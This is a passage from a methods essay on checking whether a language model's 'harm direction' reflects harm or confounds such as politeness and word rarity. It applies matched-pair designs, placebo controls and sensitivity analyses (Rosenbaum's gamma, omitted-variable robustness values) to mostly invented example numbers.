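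The effect on later layers was larger. With the full stop, a probe that could use the whole activation beat the single truth direction by 0.094 AUROC on average. Without the full stop, that advantage fell to 0.016, and truth appeared to occupy one direction in every model. Vicidomini attributes this to the identity of the last word.

Harm prompts can be given a shared ending by adding a few words. "How do I read my flatmate's messages on this phone?" and "How do I read my own messages on this phone?" share their last four words and the question mark, so any difference in the model's representations at the end must come from earlier in the prompt. That difference can still include information about the word "flatmate", so a shared ending removes the crudest effect of the edited word but not all of its influence.

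### Agreement between independent sources

Researchers could also build the direction several times from material with different flaws. If one team's harmful prompts are too long and another's are too rude, the two directions should have only harm in common. Suppose each direction is the harm effect plus an error, and the errors are equal in length and at right angles to the harm effect and to each other. If the two directions have a cosine of $c$, each then has a cosine of $\sqrt{c}$ with the harm effect. A cosine of 0.60 between them would put each about 39° from the harm effect.

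The calculation depends on the errors being unrelated. If both teams wrote most of their harmful prompts as commands, the directions could agree perfectly and both be 42° off. Two datasets do not have independent errors if the same language model wrote both, or if both were edited from the same list of harmful requests.

Zeng and colleagues compared directions from sentence pairs with directions from pairs of edited images for eight concepts, none of which was harm. In one model, the text and image directions for happy versus sad had a cosine of 0.47, and the highest cosine for any concept was 0.60, far more than random directions would give. Punctuation and word choice can't explain this agreement, because the images contain neither.

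But style can carry over from text to images. Zeng and colleagues made a direction from pairs like "I need to go" and "I gotta go", which differ only in formality. Adding it while the model generated images changed people's clothing and made rooms look more luxurious. A direction from English and French sentences produced ornate, French-looking buildings. So if harmful texts are cold in tone and harmful images are gloomy, a harm direction made from texts and one made from images might be similar because the texts and images share a mood.

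Disagreement is also hard to interpret. In another of their models, the cosines were close to zero for every concept except colour, but directions from text still changed the images. Llorente-Saguer's two harm directions both worked well despite being 73° apart. Part of any disagreement may also be sampling noise. To allow for this, researchers can split each dataset in half, compute a direction from each half, and measure how well the two directions agree. Directions from different sources can't be expected to agree more than directions from the same source. Vicidomini makes a similar correction when comparing how 14 models arrange their truth directions for different categories of fact.

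It is more informative to apply each direction to the other source's prompts and check the reversed cases there. If the directions tracked a shared mood rather than harm, they would produce false positives on gloomy but harmless texts.

### A protocol for 200 pairs

A small team could combine most of these designs in one dataset.

1. Write 200 mild items covering five kinds of harm, with 40 items each. Two people who don't see each other's work write 100 items each. Half of the items start as harmful prompts and half as harmless ones.
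2. Write each item as a command and as a question, in a harmful and a harmless version. This makes 800 prompts. Within each style, both versions end in the same words and punctuation.
3. Have readers who don't know the purpose of the study rate every prompt for harm, politeness and clarity. Rewrite items whose harm changes with the style.
4. Write 40 placebo pairs each for politeness, length and word rarity, half of them harmful in both versions.
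5. Write 50 harmful prompts in mild words and 50 harmless ones in alarming words, and ask the model which of them could hurt someone.
6. Compute the direction from 120 items, averaging over styles. Use 40 other items to choose the layer and the last 40 for testing, and keep all four versions of an item together.

Each test then has a result that would count against the claim that the direction tracks harm. The cut-offs are judgement calls, so the team should write them down before computing anything.

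| Test | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, with the layer chosen again each time | The real AUROC is below the top 5% of shuffled runs |
| Untrained copy of the model | It separates the test items about as well as the trained model |
| Directions from commands and from questions | They agree much less than directions from two random halves of the items |
| Placebo pairs | Changing an attribute moves the projection more than a quarter as far as changing harm |
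| The two writers | A direction from one writer's items does much worse on the other's |
| Control directions | A direction for politeness, length or word rarity separates the test items as well as the harm direction |
| Reversed cases that the model recognises | Harmful prompts in mild words do not score above harmless ones in alarming words |

If the real labels do no better than shuffled ones, the analysis has found nothing, and the team may just need more items. If the results for commands and questions disagree, that would suggest the model represents harm differently in the two styles. A single direction would then be a poor summary, even if neither version is confounded. A large placebo gap points to a particular attribute, which the team can cross with harm in the next version of the dataset.

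The reversed cases most directly test whether the direction tracks harm or vocabulary, but 50 prompts on each side give only a rough estimate. A direction unrelated to the labels would score an AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of such tests, so 0.58 would not be a pass. If the model recognises only half of the mild requests, the range is wider. The team should run this test only once. If they keep adjusting the direction until it passes, the reversed cases become training data, and they will need to write new ones.

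## How strong would a hidden difference have to be to explain the direction?

Even in a careful design, researchers balance only the attributes they thought of. A critic can always suggest another, such as sarcasm or a slightly more hurried tone, and no one can rule out an attribute without measuring it.

Smoking researchers faced this objection in the 1950s, when the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues responded in 1959 by calculating how strong such a hidden cause would have to be, a kind of calculation called *sensitivity analysis*. If smoking had no effect, the hidden trait would have to be more common among smokers than non-smokers by at least the same factor as lung cancer was (Wu and Li 2023, *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies*).

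Nobody seems to have published a sensitivity analysis of a harm direction, so the examples about harm below apply the general methods to invented numbers.

### Fitting and testing on different pairs

The simplest analysis starts by counting the pairs in which the harmful prompt has the higher projection. The count is meaningful only if the direction was computed from other pairs.

Suppose that the activations have 4,096 numbers and the two prompts in each of 100 pairs differ only by random noise. The difference in means is the average of the 100 pair differences, so each pair has pulled the direction slightly towards its own difference. That pull is small, but the noise from the other 99 pairs is smaller still, by a factor of about

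$$\sqrt{4096/99} \approx 6.4$$

The harmful prompt would therefore project higher in practically all 100 pairs, even though the direction represents nothing. Real activations vary mostly along fewer dimensions, so the problem is less extreme. But even with noise in only 100 dimensions, the harmful prompt would project higher in about 84 of the 100 pairs. In new pairs, it would project higher about half the time.

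*The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies whether a model's answers are correct, avoids this problem by computing a direction from 200 questions and steering with it on 617 others. The protocol for 200 pairs uses the same kind of split.

### Rosenbaum's gamma

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed the standard sensitivity analysis for matched pairs. It uses gamma (Γ), which *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions* (2020) defines as the largest factor by which two matched units can differ in their odds of treatment. For prompts, gamma is the largest factor by which a hidden attribute could change a prompt's odds of being the harmful member of its pair.

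If the two prompts have odds $o_1$ and $o_2$ of being harmful, and exactly one of them is, the probability that it is the first one is

$$\frac{o_1}{o_1 + o_2} \le \frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}$$

Now suppose that harm has no effect on the projection. One prompt in each pair still projects higher, but for some other reason. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden bias, and the harmful prompt is equally likely to be the higher or the lower one. If Γ is larger, the worst case is that the hidden attribute favours the higher prompt in every pair. The harmful prompt then projects higher with probability $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$, and the chance that this happens in at least $t$ of $n$ pairs is

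$$\sum_{k=t}^{n} \binom{n}{k} \left(\frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{1}{1+\Gamma}\right)^{n-k}$$

Suppose that the harmful prompt projects higher in 80 of 100 test pairs. Without hidden bias, the chance of 80 or more is less than one in a billion. With Γ = 3, it could be as high as 15%. This maximum chance reaches 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance, at a Γ of about 2.6. The table gives the Γ at which it reaches 5% for several results.

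| Pairs in which the harmful prompt projects higher | Largest Γ at which the result is still significant |
|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 1.05 |
| 70 of 100 | 1.6 |
| 80 of 100 | 2.6 |
| 90 of 100 | 5.1 |
| 100 of 100 | 33 |

Collecting more pairs makes the result robust to a stronger hidden attribute, but only up to a limit. If the harmful prompt projects higher in 80% of pairs, the result survives a Γ of up to about 2.0 with 40 pairs, 2.6 with 100 and 3.5 with 1,000. No number of pairs would let it survive a Γ above 4, because a hidden attribute that strong would produce the 80% by itself.

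Wu and Li describe another way to interpret these values. If harm has no effect on the projection, researchers who observe 80 of 100 can be 95% confident that at least one pair has a hidden bias above 2.6. They then have to decide whether a bias that large is plausible.

### Is 2.6 a lot?

In medicine, a Γ of 2.6 can be fairly reassuring. Lin, Fogarty and Xu (2026), in *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies*, reanalyse a famous study that matched smokers with similar non-smokers. In 122 pairs, exactly one of the two men died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those pairs it was the smoker. This result holds up to a Γ of about 5.6. Researchers have since linked some gene variants to both smoking and lung cancer, but those variants are associated with differences in cancer risk of only around 30%.

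Texts can differ much more systematically than people do. Suppose the harmful prompt contains the rarer word in 90 of 100 test pairs, which gives odds of 90 to 10, or 9. If the rarer word always raised the projection, word rarity alone would make the harmful prompt project higher in 90 pairs, so finding that it projects higher in 80 would be no evidence of a harm effect. A hidden attribute as unbalanced as word rarity could have the same effect on the projections. With a Γ of 9, only a result close to 100 of 100 pairs would be evidence of a harm effect.

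The number of pairs in which the attribute differs also matters. If the harmful prompt has the rarer word in 45 pairs and the more common word in 5, and the words are equally common in the other 50, the odds are still 9. But word rarity can't affect the result in those 50 pairs, so without a harm effect, the harmful prompt would project higher in at most 70 of the 100 on average. The chance of 80 or more would be about 1%.

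If an attribute differs in the same way in every pair, its odds are infinite, and no finite Γ bounds them. For example, if every harmless prompt is slightly more polite than its partner, politeness alone could explain even a result of 100 of 100.

### When some pairs are much worse than others

A single Γ for the whole dataset can also be too pessimistic, since one pair with unlimited bias would make it infinite. Wu and Li therefore allow unlimited bias in some pairs and limit it only in the rest. In their example, 512 smokers are each matched with two non-smokers, and the smokers have more cadmium in their blood. The usual analysis gives a Γ of about 82. With their method, Wu and Li also find that hidden bias could explain the result only if it were above 11 in at least 70% of the matched groups, which is harder to believe than one group with an extreme bias.

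The harmful prompt projects higher in 80 of the 100 harm pairs. In the worst case, those 80 include every badly biased pair. If there are 10 badly biased pairs, the result holds up to a Γ of about 2.3 in the other 90. If there are 20, it holds up to about 1.9 in the other 80. Even 45 badly biased pairs could not explain the result if the other 55 had no hidden bias.

Researchers who know something about how each pair was made can also set different limits for different pairs. Suppose one writer produced half the pairs carefully and another produced the rest in a hurry. With a Γ of 1.5 for the careful half and 4 for the rest, the worst-case chance of 80 or more is still under 2%, compared with more than half if Γ is 4 for every pair.

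These calculations assume that pairs are independent. If 25 items each have four versions, the resulting 100 pairs provide much less evidence than 100 independent pairs would, so researchers should count items rather than pairs.

### Imperfect matches

Rosenbaum's original method also assumes that paired items match exactly on everything measured. Prompts paired by embedding similarity almost never do. *Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies with Flexible Matched Designs* (Li, 2024) shows that the same calculation can still be valid, but Γ then has to cover both hidden differences and the measured differences that remain after matching.

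For example, suppose that a leftover difference in length changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. If the result survives a total Γ of 2.6, this leaves about

$$2.6 / 1.5 \approx 1.7$$

for everything hidden.

Li's simulations show that poor matches alone can produce false evidence of an effect. Each simulated dataset had 1,000 units and one measured covariate, with no treatment effect and no hidden confounder. A test that treated the matches as exact still gave p-values close to zero in most of the datasets. In the typical dataset, the bias was above 2.7 in about a fifth of the pairs and around 150,000 in the worst pair.

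Researchers can correct for the covariate by estimating how it affects the outcome, but Li's method requires separate data for this estimate. In medicine, this can mean finding another group of patients. For prompts, the extra data are easy to get. Researchers can run a few thousand additional harmless prompts through the model, measure how length and word rarity affect the projection, and subtract the predicted effect from the test pairs.

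In the simulations, this correction gave accurate p-values when the estimate used the right kind of model. With a more flexible estimate, the p-values were moderately inaccurate, and Li fixed this by allowing for an extra bias of 5–10%. Discarding the pairs with the largest covariate differences also helped.

### Does the worst case have to be so bad?

The usual calculation assumes that the hidden attribute perfectly predicts the outcome. In the smoking study, this would mean in all 122 pairs, the man who died had the risk gene and his partner did not. Lin, Fogarty and Xu consider this unrealistic and add a second number, $g$, that limits how well the attribute can predict the outcome.

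In one version of their method, the man who died has the gene with probability $1-g$ and his partner with probability $g$. Applied to prompts, this changes the worst-case probability that the harmful prompt projects higher to

$$g + (1-2g)\,\frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}$$

With $g = 0$, this is the usual formula. With $g = 0.1$, the smoking result holds up to a Γ of 14.5 instead of 5.6, and the harm result (80 of 100) holds up to about 3.5 instead of 2.6. A more cautious version of the method gives 8.8 for the smoking study.

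This adjustment would be risky for a harm direction. With $g = 0.1$, the probability cannot exceed 0.9, however large Γ is, so the adjusted analysis would rule out any hidden attribute as the explanation for a result of 100 of 100. But an attribute that differs in every pair could easily produce that result if the direction reflects the attribute. This is more likely for a direction than for a disease, because a direction computed from unbalanced pairs includes the imbalance, and test pairs written in the same way are then likely to align with that direction. Researchers would need a good reason to set $g$ above zero.

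### How far could the direction tilt?

Surviving a large Γ is evidence that harm affects the projection, but it doesn't show that the direction is mostly harm. In the earlier example with commands, the tilted direction was 42° from the harm effect, yet making a prompt harmful still raised the prompt's projection onto it, so the tilted direction would pass the test on pairs with no hidden bias.

The angle between the direction and the harm effect depends on the hidden attribute's contribution, which in the bias formula is the attribute's effect multiplied by its average difference within pairs. If this contribution is at right angles to the harm effect and $r$ times as long, the angle is $\arctan r$.

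| Length of the hidden contribution, relative to the harm effect | Tilt | Share of the direction's squared length due to harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27° | 80% |
| 1 | 45° | 50% |
| 2 | 63° | 20% |

Assuming a right angle is a simplification. A contribution half as long as the harm effect can tilt the direction by up to 30° if it partly opposes harm. If it points the same way as harm, it doesn't tilt the direction but makes the harm effect look larger than it is.

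In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) show how large a tilt can get. They computed steering vectors for ten concepts, none of them specifically harm, by subtracting the average over all the concepts from each concept's mean activation. They then unbalanced the topics, so that about 90% of the examples came from one of five topic groups. The resulting vectors had a cosine of up to 0.85 with the topic direction. If topic is at right angles to the concepts, a cosine of 0.85 means that topic's contribution was about 1.6 times as long as the rest of the vector, a tilt of 58°.

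The vectors also steered much worse, with scores falling from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, but this requires knowing what to remove. The paper's method reached 0.543 without topic labels by favouring directions in which the target concept varies and the other concepts don't. It would be less useful against an attribute that varies only among the harmful prompts, because it would treat that attribute as part of the concept. Topic was also far more unbalanced here than it should be in minimal pairs.

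### Estimating the contribution from placebo pairs

Placebo pairs can show how large a contribution is realistic. Suppose readers rate politeness on a ten-point scale, the two versions in the politeness placebo pairs differ by 4 points on average, and the average difference in activation has length 2. Each point of politeness then contributes a length of 0.5. If the two sides of the harm pairs differ by 1.2 points, politeness contributes a vector of length 0.6 to the harm direction.

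The placebo pairs also give the direction of this vector, so researchers can subtract it. Suppose that the remaining vector has length 1.4. It may still include a hidden contribution of length $s$. If that contribution is at right angles to the harm effect, the tilt is

$$\arcsin\left(\frac{s}{1.4}\right)$$

A hidden attribute that contributes as much as politeness did would tilt the direction by about 25°. To tilt it by 45°, the attribute would have to contribute about 1.65 times as much as politeness did, and to tilt it by 63°, about 2.1 times as much. Several smaller hidden attributes could together produce the same tilts.

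This comparison is more informative than an angle alone, because people can discuss whether the writers are likely to have missed something more important than politeness. A single hidden contribution of 1.0 looks unlikely if they have already measured length, tone and word rarity and found that each contributes less than 0.2, but not if politeness was the first attribute they checked.

Noise can make a contribution look larger than it is. Suppose that the activation difference in each placebo pair includes a random part of length 3. Averaged over 40 pairs, it still has a length of about

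$$3/\sqrt{40} \approx 0.47$$

so even an attribute with no effect would seem to have one. To avoid this, researchers can divide the placebo pairs into two halves and take the dot product of the two average differences. The noise in the two halves is unrelated, so on average the dot product equals the true squared length.

### Regression on pair differences

Harm pairs can also provide an estimate of these effects, as long as the attributes differ by varying amounts. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference in activation in pair $i$, and $\Delta_{ik}$ the difference in attribute $k$. Researchers can fit the regression

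$$\delta_i = \tau + \sum_k \Delta_{ik}\,\gamma_k + \epsilon_i$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is the effect of one unit of attribute $k$, and $\tau$ is the predicted difference for a pair that differs in harm but in none of the measured attributes. We can use $\tau$ as the harm direction instead of the ordinary difference in means.

Suppose the harmful prompt is 2 words longer in a third of the pairs, 4 words longer in another third and 6 words longer in the rest, and the average differences in projection for these groups are 3, 4 and 5. Each extra word seems to add 0.5, and the regression line predicts a difference of 2 when the lengths are equal. In this regression, length therefore accounts for half of the overall average difference of 4.

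None of these pairs have equal lengths, so the estimate of 2 is an extrapolation. If the first two extra words added 2 to the projection instead of 1, the data would look the same, but the harm effect would be only 1.

Extrapolation also makes the estimate less precise. With one attribute whose differences have mean $\bar\Delta$ and standard deviation $s$, the standard error of $\tau$ is larger than that of the ordinary mean by a factor of

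$$\sqrt{1 + (\bar\Delta / s)^2}$$

In this example, the factor is about 2.6. If almost every harmful prompt were 4 words longer, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the factor would be 10. If every harmful prompt were exactly 4 words longer, the regression couldn't separate length from harm at all.

Researchers can write some pairs in which the harmful prompt is longer and some in which it is shorter, so that equal lengths fall within the range of the data. They can also add placebo pairs to the regression, leaving out $\tau$ for them because they don't differ in harm. Researchers can then estimate the effect of length directly from the placebo pairs, but only if length has the same effect in them as in the harm pairs.

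More data of the same kind doesn't remove the error caused by attributes missing from the regression. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves a version of this for models with additive effects. When such a model leaves out an attribute, the estimated effects of the included variables absorb whatever part of the missing attribute's effect those variables can predict. In the paper's simulations with artificial images, the error remained as the training set grew but disappeared when the missing attribute was added as a control.

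Adding every attribute anyone can think of would also cause problems. With 100 pairs and 60 attributes, the estimates would be very noisy, and some of the attributes might be part of the harm.

### Bounds on omitted attributes

With regression, as with Γ, we can ask how strong an attribute left out of the analysis would have to be to change the conclusion. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) answer this with a *robustness value*, the share of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome that a hidden attribute would have to explain to reduce the estimated effect to zero. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes it as a standard figure to report alongside a regression.

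Suppose that harm explains 20% of the variation in the projection that the measured attributes leave unexplained. Let $f^2 = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. The robustness value is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right) \approx 0.39$$

A hidden attribute could therefore remove the whole effect if it explained 39% of the remaining variation in both the harm labels and the projection. Cinelli and Hazlett also consider an extreme scenario in which the hidden attribute explains all the remaining variation in the projection. It would then need to explain only 20% of the remaining variation in the harm labels to remove the effect.

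The two shares can differ. An attribute that favours the harmful prompt in 90 of 100 pairs, as word rarity did above, explains about 64% of the variation in the labels within pairs. It would need to explain only about 14% of the remaining variation in the projection. Unlike Γ, this method accounts for how strongly the attribute affects the projection.

Lin and colleagues extend this approach to texts in their work on isolated effects, without assuming a linear regression. They start from an incomplete description of everything in a text other than the attribute of interest. For a harm direction, the description could be a list of ratings or an embedding, and the outcome $Y$ would be the projection onto a direction computed from other prompts. Their bound depends on two quantities that researchers can estimate:

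$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[(Y - \hat Y)^2\right], \qquad \nu^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[w^2\right]$$

*Fidelity*, $\sigma^2$, is the average squared error when a model predicts the outcome from the harm label and the description. *Overlap*, $\nu^2$, is the average squared weight $w$ used to balance the two groups. For an average effect over the whole collection, a harmful prompt's weight is 1 divided by the probability that a prompt with its description is harmful. A harmless prompt's weight is −1 divided by the probability that a prompt with its description is harmless. Lower values are better for both measures, despite their names.

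If the estimated effect is $\hat\tau$ and the true one is $\tau^*$, the error is bounded by

$$|\hat\tau - \tau^*| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

$C_Y$ measures how much the omitted attributes would improve the prediction of the outcome, and $C_D$ how much they would change the weights. Researchers can't calculate either from the data, because both depend on what is missing. They can calculate the product that would be needed to change the sign of the effect, which Lin and colleagues also call a robustness value:

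$$RV = \left|\frac{\hat\tau}{\sigma\nu}\right|$$

Suppose that harm raises the projection by 1.2, with $\sigma = 0.8$ and $\nu = 2.5$. The robustness value is

$$\frac{1.2}{0.8 \times 2.5} = 0.6$$

If the omitted attributes explained all the remaining variation in the projection ($C_Y = 1$), reaching 0.6 would require $C_D = 0.6$, which would raise $\nu^2$ by 36%, from 6.25 to 8.5. If every prompt's label is equally predictable, $\nu = 2.5$ means a classifier can predict the labels from the description with 80% accuracy, and the omitted attributes would need to raise this to about 86%. If $C_Y$ and $C_D$ were equal instead, the omitted attributes would have to explain 60% of the remaining variation in the projection and raise the accuracy to about 89%.

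### Why a better description can make things worse

These two quantities measure the trade-off between crude and detailed descriptions, since more detail usually lowers $\sigma$ but raises $\nu$. The table uses invented numbers and keeps the effect at 1.2.

| Description | Accuracy in predicting the label | σ | ν | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and punctuation | 60% | 1.0 | 2.04 | 0.59 |
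| Ratings of 20 attributes | 80% | 0.8 | 2.50 | 0.60 |
| Text embedding | 95% | 0.5 | 4.59 | 0.52 |
| Larger text embedding | 99% | 0.4 | 10.05 | 0.30 |

The smallest possible value of $\nu$ for this average effect is 2, when the description reveals nothing about the label.

Lin and colleagues found both sides of this trade-off. In one experiment, they simulated helpfulness votes for Amazon reviews, so they knew the true effects. As they described the reviews with more word categories, their estimates generally moved closer to the truth and the robustness value usually rose. But in one case the robustness value stayed about the same up to six categories and then fell sharply, as adding the last category made $\nu$ much worse.

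They also compared descriptions of Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs. One sentence embedding had a much larger $\nu^2$ than any other description, and compressing it to 200 dimensions helped. The highest robustness values came from two simpler descriptions. One used seven health-related attributes extracted by a language model, and the other combined embeddings with a list of interpretable categories. Some estimates of $\nu^2$ were negative. An average of squares can't be negative, so these estimates may indicate noise or a serious lack of overlap.

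Researchers whose harm pairs lack overlap can also estimate the effect only for the kinds of text that appear among the harmful prompts. Every kind of harmful prompt then needs comparable harmless ones, but kinds of text that appear only among the harmless prompts cause no problem.

A robustness value of 0.6 is hard to judge by itself. Lin and colleagues suggest leaving out attributes known to matter and calculating the resulting $C_Y$ and $C_D$. In the Reddit data, they left out categories such as exercise and healing, then masked the drug names and words about weight. None of these omissions was enough to change the sign of the estimated effect. For a harm direction, researchers could leave out politeness or word rarity in the same way.

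But the confidence intervals in the Reddit data were wide and included zero. Omitted attributes of that strength would not have reversed the sign of the estimate, though the sign could still have been wrong because of sampling error.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) may be the closest published application to language models' internal representations. It bounds how badly a model could perform on new data when its representation omits relevant information. The bound also includes a factor for whether the omitted information that affects the outcome also affects the weights. If this factor were one half in the harm example, $C_Y C_D$ would have to be 1.2 instead of 0.6. Researchers who don't know the factor should set it to 1.

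### Questions that sensitivity analysis cannot answer

All these methods fail for an attribute that changes in the same way whenever harm does. Only reversed cases, where either harm or the attribute is present without the other, can help.

The calculations also depend on what counts as harm. Researchers have to decide whether alarming words are part of the harm or a confounder before they can say which differences are hidden biases, so they can't use Γ to make that decision.

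Comparing a hidden attribute with measured ones also requires judgement. Politeness, for example, is a useful benchmark only if it is among the strongest attributes likely to differ between the prompts. Researchers tend to measure what is easy to measure, such as length, and those attributes may not be the most important.

Even a direction that passes every test may play no role in the model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that later layers may never use a property that a probe can detect. Sensitivity analysis of projections can't show whether they use it.

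*Position* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, and finds that the papers it audited often left them unstated. Researchers studying a harm direction could state theirs in a sentence or two. For example, they could report that the result holds if no hidden attribute changes the odds by more than a factor of 2.6 in any pair, and that word rarity, the most unbalanced attribute they measured, had odds of 9. Readers could then see that the evidence is weak, even though the harmful prompt projected higher in 80 of 100 pairs.
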